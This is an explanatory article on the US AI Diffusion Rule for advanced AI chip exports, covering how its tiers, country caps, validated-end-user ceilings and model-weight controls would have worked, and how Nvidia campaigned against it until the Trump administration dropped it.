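# Nvidia's campaign against the AI Diffusion Rule and the rule's withdrawal

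## AI chips and US export controls before January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was a US regulation on exports of advanced AI chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, in its last week in office. It would have required a government licence to send such chips to any country, with standing permissions for close allies and limits on how much computing power most other countries could buy. Nvidia, the California company that designs most of these chips, publicly attacked the rule, as did other companies and several governments. In May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the law until November 2026, when a new regulation removed most of it.

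Many of the AI Diffusion Rule's mechanisms predated it. The United States had been tightening its chip controls since October 2022, mainly to keep advanced chips from China, and the rule extended them to the rest of the world.

### The chips and the company that sells them

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. That arithmetic is mostly multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, and an accelerator has thousands of small units that do this at the same time. Nvidia's accelerators developed from its graphics processing units, which is why people still call them GPUs. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022, and it became the chip with which other accelerators are usually compared.

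Developers need these chips in bulk to train a model. They write the model's structure as code, feed it huge amounts of data, and use an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. The weights are the valuable part, since the structure is often public knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, noted in the rule's preamble that training the most advanced models takes large clusters of linked chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computing power behind frontier training runs has doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years. Finished models also need chips, because producing each answer requires new calculations with the weights.

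Governments that want some influence over AI tend to regulate chips because code and data are easy to copy and therefore hard to control. Computing power, in Ansari's summary of the case for regulating it, is detectable (big training runs draw a lot of electricity), excludable (a seller can refuse to ship a chip) and quantifiable. Ansari lists gains in algorithmic efficiency among the approach's weaknesses, because if developers learn to do the same work with fewer chips, a fixed limit on chips restrains them less each year.

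Estimates of Nvidia's share of the AI accelerator market in 2024 ranged from about 70 to 95 per cent, with AMD and the in-house chips of cloud companies such as Google and Amazon making up the rest. US chip rules set performance thresholds that apply to every manufacturer, but because Nvidia's share is so large, the thresholds largely determine which products Nvidia may sell in which countries. For the same reason, a cap on a country's chip imports is roughly a cap on Nvidia's sales there.

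### How a US export control works

US export controls mostly work by requiring companies to get government permission before exporting certain items. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the President to regulate exports and, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress, directs him to do so primarily through the Commerce Department. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Export Administration Regulations, which include a long list of goods, software and technology, each with a code. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them 4A090.

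An exporter looks up the item, then the destination, then the buyer. If the regulations require a licence for that combination, the exporter must apply to BIS, which reviews applications together with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. BIS publishes in advance how it is inclined to decide. An application has almost no chance under a presumption of denial. If the presumption is approval, the exporter mainly faces delay and paperwork, and the government can review the deal.

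A licence exception lets exporters ship without a licence if they meet certain conditions. In 2023, for example, BIS created one called Notified Advanced Computing. It covers some powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in high-end gaming computers, and some weaker data-centre chips.

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and a chip can go from Taiwan to a buyer in Dubai without entering America. The Bureau of Industry and Security regulates such sales through "foreign direct product" rules. As the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains, the United States claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made items if their makers used American technology, software or tools. Each rule applies only to particular combinations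 of items, destinations, users or uses. The 2022 controls extended this jurisdiction to advanced chips bound for China, and the AI Diffusion Rule would make it worldwide.

BIS usually makes these changes by interim final rule, a regulation that takes legal effect before public comments are collected. Companies have complained about this for years. Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), answering comments on the 2022 controls, defended the practice by arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and equipment. Some other complaints from that round returned almost unchanged in 2025. One commenter thought that only a small group of specialists could understand the rules. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would take the business that American companies gave up.

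The AI Diffusion Rule was also an interim final rule, but with an unusually long delay before compliance. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. Nearly all of that delay fell under the next administration. Because the rule was already in legal force, removing it required another regulation, not just an announcement. When Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, the text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, as Commerce acknowledged to GAO.

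### How the rules measure a chip

Regulators need a number that separates advanced chips from ordinary ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security settled in October 2023 on total processing performance, or TPP. To compute it, take the trillions of multiply-and-add operations that the chip can theoretically perform each second, double that figure (the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately), and multiply by the length in bits of the numbers going in. If a chip has several processing units, add up their totals. An H100 working on 8-bit numbers manages about 989.5 trillion multiply-and-adds a second, so:

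TPP of an H100 = 2 × 989.5 × 8 ≈ 15,800

With 16-bit numbers, the chip runs at half the speed but the bit length doubles, so the product of the two is the same. Nvidia also advertises twice the speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but BIS counts only the "dense" speed.

The main threshold for a controlled chip is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is also controlled if its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without this second test, a buyer could get around the main threshold by combining a larger number of smaller chips.

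TPP adds up across chips, so it can also describe a shipment, a data centre or a whole country's purchases. A thousand H100s have a combined TPP of 15.8 million. Dividing any TPP total by 15,800 converts it to H100-equivalents, which are much easier to picture.

### The controls of 2022 to 2024

BIS introduced the first controls on 7 October 2022, requiring a licence to send advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China or to certain companies on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that face special restrictions. It also restricted chipmaking equipment, because limiting chip sales would achieve little if China could make its own. BIS cited military uses of the chips, chiefly weapons design and faster battlefield decisions, as well as mass surveillance.

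The 2022 definition covered only chips that combined high performance with a very fast connection to other chips, so Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its best products with slower connections. BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023 and brought both chips under control. Any company could be expected to sell the fastest chip permitted, but the episode established a pattern in which regulators set a limit and Nvidia designed a product to fall just under it.

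The 2023 update also extended the licence requirement to more countries. Besides China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, it now covered two groups of countries that BIS lists as concerns for other reasons, except close US partners. In a note on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown put the number of additional countries at 40 and said they were added because of a heightened risk of diversion, meaning that chips sold to a permitted buyer would end up in China. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among the 40. BIS set a presumption of approval for the additional countries and kept the presumption of denial for the embargoed countries and Macau.

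That presumption of denial also applied to Chinese companies outside China. An exporter needed a licence to ship the chips anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country.

In 2024 BIS tried to make some exports easier and tightened controls on others. It had long run a small "validated end user" (VEU) programme that let approved companies in China and India receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. On 2 October 2024 it opened a version for data centres in any country to which AI chip exports required a licence, except embargoed countries. In December it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an accelerator, and on more chipmaking equipment.

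The Federal Register (2024) set out demanding terms. An operator had to list its current and potential customers and disclose dealings with parties on US sanctions lists. It also had to describe its physical security and cybersecurity, explain how much computing power each use would need, and accept on-site reviews by American officials. Once approved, it would report to BIS twice a year. The agencies would also consider whether the operator's government had given the United States assurances about safe use, so approval depended partly on diplomacy. One sample condition was a promise not to provide computing power above set thresholds to entities or countries of concern. Such a condition covers remote access, in which customers use chips over a network without taking delivery of them. Ordinary controls on shipments do not cover that use.

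### The two gaps at the end of 2024

Officials in the Biden administration thought these controls still left two problems. One was diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries with no licence requirement. The 2023 headquarters test formally covered such subsidiaries, but it worked only if the seller knew who was behind the buyer. A sale to an apparently independent company in Malaysia or Singapore needed no licence, so nobody in Washington reviewed it. (BIS brought both countries under licensing because of diversion risk, but only in November 2026.) Ansari argues that chip controls depend on being able to check who is using a chip after the sale and to spot diversion through third countries, and that the controls themselves provide neither ability.

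The other problem was the growth of very large AI data centres abroad. The earlier controls were based on the idea that even a few advanced chips could help a hostile military, and they barely addressed how many chips a friendly or neutral country should have. By late 2024 that looked like an omission, because the Bureau of Industry and Security expected that by the end of the decade leading developers would build clusters many times larger than any that then existed, some of them outside the United States. An adversary could benefit from gaining access to a cluster big enough to train a frontier model. A thief could also copy the trained model's weights and send them anywhere immediately. The agency believed this risk existed even in allied countries with good export controls of their own.

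This question was most pressing in the Gulf. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia had capital and cheap energy and were eager to host AI infrastructure, and American companies wanted to work with them. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Exports to both countries had needed licences since 2023, but each licence covered one transaction, and the VEU programme set security terms without capping the total a country could receive.

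BIS accepted that American developers might need large clusters overseas to keep their lead, and that foreign companies could find good uses for the technology that American ones would miss. It therefore did not want to stop all building abroad, but it believed it lacked a way to decide how much computing power should go where, and on what security terms. The tiers and country caps of the AI Diffusion Rule were meant to provide one.

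### Timeline, January 2025 to November 2026

- **13 January 2025:** The AI Diffusion Rule takes effect, with compliance due from 15 May.
- **13 May 2025:** BIS announces that it is rescinding the rule and will replace it. It stops enforcing the rule's requirements, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, but leaves the text in place.
- **19 November 2025:** Senator Elizabeth Warren asks GAO whether the announcement was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress review new regulations. GAO later finds, by Pillsbury's account, that the non-enforcement part was.
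- **January 2026:** BIS begins case-by-case review of exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. Baker McKenzie notes that formal rescission of the Diffusion Rule has still not happened.
- **26 February 2026:** BIS sends a final rule to the White House for review. Its stated plan for the measure is to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and issue a simpler framework.
- **13 March 2026:** The White House regulatory office announces that BIS has withdrawn the draft, as reported in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).
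- **19 November 2026:** A new interim final rule removes most of the Diffusion Rule and adds controls on remote access by Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

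## How the AI Diffusion Rule would have worked

The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to keep the largest AI training clusters in the United States and a few allied countries, while allowing smaller quantities of chips to go almost anywhere else. Jake Sullivan, Biden's National Security Advisor, described the aim similarly in BIS's press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo added in the same release that the controls should not stifle innovation or American technological leadership.

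The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) thought that slowing the spread of the newest models and the biggest clusters would give the government time to learn what each generation of models could do, and developers time to work out safeguards, before the technology was widespread. People abroad could still use American models over the internet, because BIS put no new restrictions on apps or programming interfaces. BIS also wanted data-centre operators to accept strict security conditions, and it expected a modest default limit on chips to encourage them to apply for a status that came with a much higher limit. The dispute with Nvidia came to centre on whether this approach would have worked.

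### A licence for every destination

From 15 May 2025, the rule would by default have required a licence to send a chip above the main performance thresholds, or a computer containing one, to any country. The requirement would also have covered re-exports from one foreign country to another, transfers within a country and, through a widened foreign direct product rule, chips made abroad.

On its own, this would have required a BIS licence for every AI server shipment worldwide, so the drafters added exceptions. Companies could export powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, without a licence to any buyer with no link to an arms-embargoed country. The 2023 rules still applied to somewhat weaker chips that fell below the main thresholds.

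Another exception protected the supply chain. Private companies that develop, make or store the chips could receive them without a licence in any country not under embargo, and these chips did not count towards the country's limit. Without this exception, a server factory in Mexico or Malaysia could have used up its country's limit on machines bound for Texas. Companies using the exception could not train AI models on the chips and had to count the chips coming in and going out. BIS estimated that companies would make only about 800 extra submissions because of the whole rule.

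What happened to any other shipment depended on where it was going and, just as much, on where the buyer had its headquarters.

### Allies and arms-embargoed countries

Buyers in 18 places would have had almost unrestricted access to advanced AI chips. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. The other six were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it chose them because their governments had measures against diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies.

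Suppose a French cloud company orders chips for a data centre in Marseille. The seller tells the buyer how the regulations classify the chips. The buyer signs a one-time certificate, promising not to use the chips for prohibited purposes, pass them to anyone based outside the allied group, or rent them to such outsiders for training frontier models. If the buyer's total reaches 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the seller must send the certificate to BIS before the first shipment. After that, the French company can buy any number of chips for France.

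To use this exception, a buyer had to be both located and headquartered in the allied group. An Indian company's Frankfurt subsidiary could not have used it, even though the chips would have been in Germany.

BIS kept its existing presumption of denial for arms-embargoed countries and Macau, even when their companies bought in other countries. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists more than twenty such countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cambodia and Venezuela.

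### The middle tier: small orders and the country cap

All other countries were in the middle tier. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts their number at approximately 120, which looks low, because subtracting the other two groups from the 193 members of the United Nations leaves around 150. The tier included India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as well as 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland. The licence requirement was new for Poland and India, but not for the Gulf states.

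The easiest route for a middle-tier buyer was an exception for small orders. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 H100s

These chips would not have counted against the country cap. The rule required the buyer to certify that it was still within its limit, and the seller to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of the export. For a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, the seller would also have had to notify BIS in advance.

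BIS closed two loopholes. It treated the ultimate parent company as the buyer, so a corporate group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. It also required sellers to ship directly to the buyer, without distributors. *New BIS License Type C75* announced a code for these shipments in the government's export filing system.

A buyer that wanted more had to apply for a licence. BIS would presume approval until its licences for the buyer's country reached the cap of 790 million TPP, and would then switch to a policy of denial.

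790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

The White House used the same conversion, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The quota of 50,000 was a total for the three years from 2025 to 2027. Chips that reached the country before 2025 did not count towards it, and a chip stopped counting if it failed, got lost or moved elsewhere.

Every middle-tier country would have had the same cap, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, could have licensed as much computing power as Malta. Because the Bureau of Industry and Security set the cap in total processing performance, it would have allowed fewer chips as chips improved. A country could have imported about 50,000 H100s under the cap, but only about 25,000 chips with twice the performance.

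All licence applicants in a country shared one allowance, so timing would have mattered. BIS required a firm purchase order with each application and cut the normal life of these licences from four years to one, presumably to stop anyone reserving part of the allowance without buying chips. It also promised to publish how much of each country's allowance it had licensed. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) offered a dashboard for this, with an update dated 10 February 2025.

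A government could as much as double its country's cap, to 1.58 billion TPP or 100,000 H100s, by assuring the US government that it would protect the chips. A company applying for a licence could prompt talks about such assurances by naming officials in its own government for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to contact. BIS included a heading in the regulations for countries that had given assurances, but listed none under it on publication day.

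### Validated end users

The country cap limited the total computing power that buyers without special status could import into a country. Chips that went to a validated end user (VEU) did not count against it. BIS split the data-centre VEU programme it had opened in October 2024 into a national and a universal version.

A company headquartered almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries could apply to be a national VEU. It needed a separate authorisation for each country where it wanted to build, and in each it got its own ceiling, which rose over time:

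| Period | Ceiling per company, per country (TPP) | H100-equivalents, approx. |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025 Q2 | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025 Q3 | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025 Q4 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026 Q1 | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026 Q2 | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026 Q3 | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026 Q4 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

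Dividing any of the TPP figures by 15,825, very close to the TPP of an H100, gives an exact multiple of 10,000, so the drafters evidently started from round numbers of chips. The ceilings covered everything the company had installed in the country, not new purchases each quarter. The Bureau of Industry and Security set them about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Several national VEUs could operate in the same country, each with its own full ceiling.

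BIS was inconsistent about whether national VEU status required an arrangement between the United States and the host government. In one provision, it wrote that it "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving a national VEU. In another, it made such an arrangement a condition of eligibility and added that it might revoke the status if either government withdrew. On the stricter reading, a company in a country without one could not qualify, however good its security was.

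Universal VEU status was open only to companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 allies. A single approval would let such a company build in any country not under an arms embargo. BIS planned to decide on complete applications within 30 days, and the company then had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a data centre in a new location. Its limits were shares of all the advanced chips that it, its parents and its subsidiaries owned:

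- At most 25 per cent could be outside the United States and the 18 allies.
- At most 7 per cent could be in any single country outside that group.
- An American company could have at most 50 per cent outside the United States.

In the regulation, the 7 per cent limit applies to each country separately. The White House fact sheet that accompanied the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is easy to misread as setting a combined limit, because it gives 7 per cent as the share that a company could place "in countries around the world". It estimates this share at hundreds of thousands of chips.

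Because these limits were percentages, a company could place more chips abroad by adding chips at home. For every 100,000 chips that an American company added in the United States, it could have put about 7,000 more in Poland and 7,000 more in India, as long as it stayed within the 25 per cent limit.

Both kinds of VEU had to meet a standard equivalent to FedRAMP High, the US government's most demanding security baseline for commercial cloud services, and have an accredited outside assessor check this every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators had to check whether anyone with unescorted access had worked for the government of an arms-embargoed country. They also had to end their reliance on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in those countries, and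 report their chip holdings to BIS twice a year. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they would check that the chips were still in the right country. BIS suggested timing the signals between the chips and nearby secure servers.

A VEU would also have needed separate permission from BIS to train a frontier model outside the allied group or for a customer based outside it. Without it, a big cluster in a middle-tier country could still have run models, trained smaller ones and done limited fine-tuning on the largest.

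### The control on model weights

The rule also put AI models under export control for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a new code, 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. It chose training computation as a reasonable proxy for what a model can do, and said it would consider better measures if they emerged. BIS saw little point in controlling models below the threshold because they were already in use worldwide.

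For a simple network, a developer could estimate the total from two numbers. Running one piece of training data through a model with N weights takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. With D pieces of data, then:

Training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

By this formula, a model with one trillion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion pieces of data, which for a language model are words or fragments of words.

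The total included operations spent on fine-tuning and, in some cases, on another model. If more than 10 per cent of the training used unpublished data that a single other model had generated, the developer had to add the operations spent generating the data. If that other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it as well. This would have made it harder to stay under the threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one.

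The rule would have required a licence to send controlled weights anywhere in the world. BIS would have presumed approval for the allied group and denial for everyone else. An exception would have let companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country hold the weights in any country not under embargo, if the facility met the main security requirements for VEUs. An American developer could therefore have run its best model from a data centre in India, but selling the weights to an Indian company would have required a licence that BIS expected to refuse.

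BIS exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of none trained above the threshold. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would have reason to steal it. As open models improved, more closed models would therefore have become exempt, regardless of how much computation was used to train them.

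A company that further trained an open model was also exempt, unless the extra training exceeded a limit. The published document is inconsistent about that limit, which is 2 × 10²⁵ operations in the explanatory part and 2.5 × 10²⁵ in the regulation. In both, the developer could instead use 25 per cent of the relevant training total if that was higher.

Another new foreign direct product rule extended the control to models that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled chips. This mattered because the country cap was less restrictive than it looked. If an H100 sustains 40 per cent of its theoretical speed at 16-bit precision, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days. A buyer with the small-order limit of 1,700 H100s would need nearly five years, but one that had somehow obtained the whole country cap of 50,000 could finish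 in about two months.

So the cap alone would not have kept a middle-tier company from training a model at the threshold. BIS seems to have been counting on frontier models moving well past that threshold by 2027. A company that trained such a model would have needed a US licence to send the weights to another company or country if the model was better than the best open one.

### An example: two companies in Poland

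Take a Polish data-centre operator and a large American cloud company that both want to build in Poland. (An Indian operator and the same American company in India would face the same numbers.)

The Polish operator can buy 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. That is about 5,100 chips over three years, which is useful for research or for serving a modest number of customers. To buy more, it has to apply for licences and compete with other buyers for Poland's allocation of 50,000. If those buyers already have licences for 45,000, the operator can get at most 5,000. If the Polish government gives the US government the assurances it wants, BIS can raise the allocation to 100,000, and the operator can get up to 55,000.

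If the operator becomes a national VEU, it gets its own ceiling of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. None of these chips count against the allowance that the other Polish buyers share.

For the American company, the answer depends on its size. Suppose it owns the equivalent of one million H100s worldwide and has universal VEU status:

- Limit in Poland: 7% × 1,000,000 = 70,000
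- Limit in all middle-tier countries together: 25% × 1,000,000 = 250,000
- Minimum in the United States: 50% × 1,000,000 = 500,000

The American company could reach its limit in Poland, India and Brazil and still have 40,000 chips to place in other middle-tier countries. But the validated Polish operator could have installed 320,000 H100s in Poland by 2027, more than four times the American company's limit there. To match that under the 7 per cent limit, the American company would need about 4.6 million H100s worldwide.

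On paper, a foreign company with national status had a more generous limit in its own country than an American company did, which is surprising for a rule usually described as favouring American cloud companies. But the American company had an easier path, because it needed only one approval for the whole world and did not have to wait for the host government to reach an arrangement with Washington. The Polish operator needed an approval specific to Poland, possibly an intergovernmental arrangement, and the money to buy and secure 320,000 chips.

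It was less clear whether the country cap applied to an American company without VEU status. In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the cap to buyers headquartered outside the allied group. In the regulation, it applied the cap to shipments to any middle-tier country, but also promised a presumption of approval to companies with allied headquarters. In its FAQ, BIS said that chips licensed to any company without VEU status would count against the host country's total.

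In 2027, Poland could have had 490,000 H100s, made up of 100,000 under a doubled cap, 320,000 at the Polish VEU and 70,000 at the American one. That is nearly ten times the 50,000 that news reports gave as Poland's limit, and more VEUs would have raised the total further. Without an arrangement or any VEUs, Poland would have been limited to 50,000 plus whatever came in through small orders.

### The dates, and who got to decide

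Some parts of the rule applied before the compliance date of 15 May 2025, which fell 120 days after publication, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). When the rule took effect on 13 January, exporters could use the new exceptions and BIS began counting licensed chips against the country caps. Chips in transit on 15 May could still be delivered under the old rules if they arrived by 16 June. VEUs had until 15 January 2026 to meet the most expensive duties, which covered the security of buildings, networks and staff.

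The Bureau of Industry and Security said it delayed compliance because the rule imposed worldwide requirements on a fast-moving industry, and it wanted companies to have time to study them and comment first. The comment period also ran until 15 May. The Federal Register's entry for the rule, BIS (2025), records 67 comments.

Donald Trump took office on 20 January, a week after the rule took effect and 115 days before anyone had to comply. Four days later, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) wrote that the rule faced an uncertain future because Trump had already repealed Biden's executive order on AI and signalled he would review the rest of Biden's AI policy. But the firm thought that keeping frontier models away from foreign adversaries might be a rare area of common ground.

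The delay made the rule much easier to drop. No exporter had yet had to follow the new requirements, and the older controls on China and the Gulf would remain in place without them. If BIS had required compliance in January, the new administration would have inherited a working system, with licences pending, caps filling up and governments negotiating for higher ones. If the rule went ahead now, Trump's officials would be the ones to impose licensing on Poland, India and most of the rest of the world. The delay also gave Nvidia and the rule's other opponents nearly four months to persuade those officials.

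## What Nvidia did to oppose the rule

Nvidia opposed the AI Diffusion Rule from before the Biden administration published it until the Trump administration dropped it. The company issued public statements and lobbied Congress and federal agencies. It also had the help of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who could get a meeting with President Trump. The public statements are easy to document, but the evidence for the private conversations is mostly anonymous sources and a disclosure form with little detail.

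### What Nvidia stood to lose

Nvidia's revenue was $130.5 billion in the financial year that ended on 26 January 2025. Customers outside the United States provided 53 per cent of it, or about $69 billion, according to Game Industry Library's summary of the annual report. *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker 'looks forward' to Trump's return* (Dangor, 2025) cited a Reuters figure of 17 per cent for China's share of revenue.

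The $69 billion overstates what the rule put at risk. Some of it came from China, where older controls applied anyway, and some from allies that would have kept almost unrestricted access. The regional figures also depend on where Nvidia sends the bill, which is often not where the chips go. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, explained the problem in Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), which covered February to April 2025. Singapore, a middle-tier country, accounted for nearly 20 per cent of billed revenue in that quarter, or close to $9 billion. But many large customers use Singapore for centralised invoicing, and Kress said that the products almost always go elsewhere. US-based customers had placed the orders behind more than 99 per cent of the H100, H200 and Blackwell revenue billed there. (Blackwell is the generation of chips after the H100 and H200.)

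So the regional figures cannot show how much Nvidia was selling to the middle tier. Those sales may not have been its main concern, because its business was growing fast and the caps would have limited sales it hoped to make over the next three years. Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2025) gives revenue of $44.1 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, up from $26.0 billion a year earlier.

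### What Nvidia told investors

Nvidia described the rule at length in its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2025), which it signed on 26 February. It told investors that the licence requirement would cover eleven named products, from the older A100 to the new GB200, and any future products that met the same definition. It counted more than 150 countries in the middle tier.

The report has a section on risks, in which Nvidia set out the harm it thought the rule might do:

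- The rule would shrink the market for American chips by limiting exports to middle-tier countries and to companies headquartered there. The limits would also apply to chips that Nvidia had sold years earlier.
- Customers would invest in alternatives outside US regulation, including foreign competitors' products.
- Nvidia and its customers would have higher costs, and other countries might retaliate against American companies with tariffs or controls of their own.
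- Licensing could delay product development and force Nvidia to move some operations out of the affected countries.
- The rule would favour a few companies with universal validated end user (VEU) status, which might then choose their own chips over Nvidia's.

The last item reveals the most about Nvidia's commercial position. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among its biggest customers, but they also design AI chips. Universal VEU status would have made it much easier for companies like these to build large data centres in middle-tier countries. An Indian company that could not buy enough Nvidia chips might have rented computing power from Amazon instead, and Amazon could have used its own chips to provide it. Nvidia would then have lost the sale to another American company, a loss that has little to do with China or national security.

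Nvidia also complained about the licences it already needed to export to the Gulf and the other countries BIS had added in 2023. These came with a presumption of approval, but Nvidia wrote that the process had been slow and the conditions onerous, even for systems too small to train frontier models. If that was accurate, the same presumption under the new country caps would not have reassured the company much.

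American companies have to tell shareholders about material risks, and their lawyers have good reason to include anything that might later go wrong, so these warnings were not forecasts. Nvidia did not put a dollar figure on any of them. But it had less reason to exaggerate to investors than to politicians, because a gloomy filing could hurt its share price.

### Statements before and after publication

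Reuters reported on the plan in December 2024. On 9 January, *Biden to further limit Nvidia AI chip exports in final push* (Hawkins and Leonard, 2025) reported that the administration wanted one more round of restrictions before leaving office. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had already lobbied against the rules without success, according to a New York Times report that Dangor cites.

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, then made the company's case in public. In an emailed statement that Reuters quoted before the rule came out, he urged Biden "to not preempt incoming President Trump" with a policy that he said would harm the economy and help America's adversaries. He was partly asking Biden to leave the decision to Trump. Nvidia had failed to persuade the Biden administration and was more hopeful about the next one.

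Finkle published a longer attack on Nvidia's blog on 13 January, the day the rule took effect. He called the rule "misguided" and a "200+ page regulatory morass", and complained that officials had drafted it "in secret and without proper legislative review". He argued that it would control technology already common in gaming computers, do nothing for US security, and weaken the competition that had put American companies ahead. He also claimed it was already damaging US interests, although most of it would not be enforceable for another 120 days.

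The post is seven paragraphs long and has little about how the rule worked. Finkle did not mention the country caps, the tiers or the security standards for data centres. He did not estimate lost sales or propose another way to stop diversion to China. Six weeks later, Nvidia described to investors a worry about cloud companies, which the post had raised only by vaguely accusing the government of trying to "rig market outcomes".

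Finkle was much more specific about party politics. In the body of the post he named Biden or his administration four times, always as a threat to American leadership. He named the first Trump administration twice, both times as the example to follow, and credited it with laying the foundation for America's success in AI. He ended by looking forward to "a return to policies that strengthen American leadership". Biden had one week left in office, so Finkle was presumably writing for Trump or someone who worked for him.

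### Was this unusual for Nvidia?

Goldman (2025), in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*, called the post "unusually blunt". By her account, Nvidia said little publicly about politics before 2023 and often left policy arguments to trade associations. Huang did not endorse a candidate in the 2024 election. In early December 2024, just after the Biden administration announced new controls on chipmaking equipment, a Wired interviewer asked him on stage how the restrictions would affect Nvidia. "Interactions with the administration have been great," he replied, and the audience laughed.

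In its annual report, Nvidia described responding to the 2022 and 2023 controls mostly with business decisions, such as moving some testing, supply and distribution work out of China and Hong Kong and developing products it could sell without a licence. Those products included the A800 and H800, until BIS controlled them too. Selling such products would have been less attractive under the AI Diffusion Rule, because Nvidia would have had to offer weaker chips to most of the world's countries to avoid the caps.

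The claim that the campaign was unusually public therefore looks right, with two qualifications. Goldman dates the start of Nvidia's interest in policy debates to 2023, when the AI boom raised its share price, so the January post continued a change already under way. Being rude at that point also carried little risk, because the outgoing administration could do little to punish the company and the incoming president was likely to enjoy criticism of his predecessor.

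### Huang's access to Trump

Huang was on a long-planned trip to Asia during Trump's inauguration, which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended. He met Trump at the White House on 31 January 2025. It was their first meeting, according to *Nvidia CEO Huang meets Trump at White House on Friday* (Lai, Hawkins and Wingrove, 2025).

An anonymous source told Lai and colleagues that the two sides had spent several weeks planning the meeting, and that its purpose was to discuss AI policy. If so, they probably started planning around the time the rule came out. But the timing made the meeting look like a response to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new R1 model had alarmed investors that week. Nvidia's shares fell 16 per cent in five days, partly because DeepSeek seemed to need fewer expensive chips than its American rivals.

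Nvidia's spokesperson said only that Huang and Trump had discussed semiconductors, AI policy and "the importance of strengthening U.S. technology and AI leadership". Trump called it a good meeting and told reporters he would eventually put tariffs on chips. GDN Online's *Trump and Nvidia CEO discuss DeepSeek, AI chip exports during meeting* quoted a source who said the two had talked about DeepSeek and tightening AI chip exports. It is not on record whether Huang asked Trump to drop the rule.

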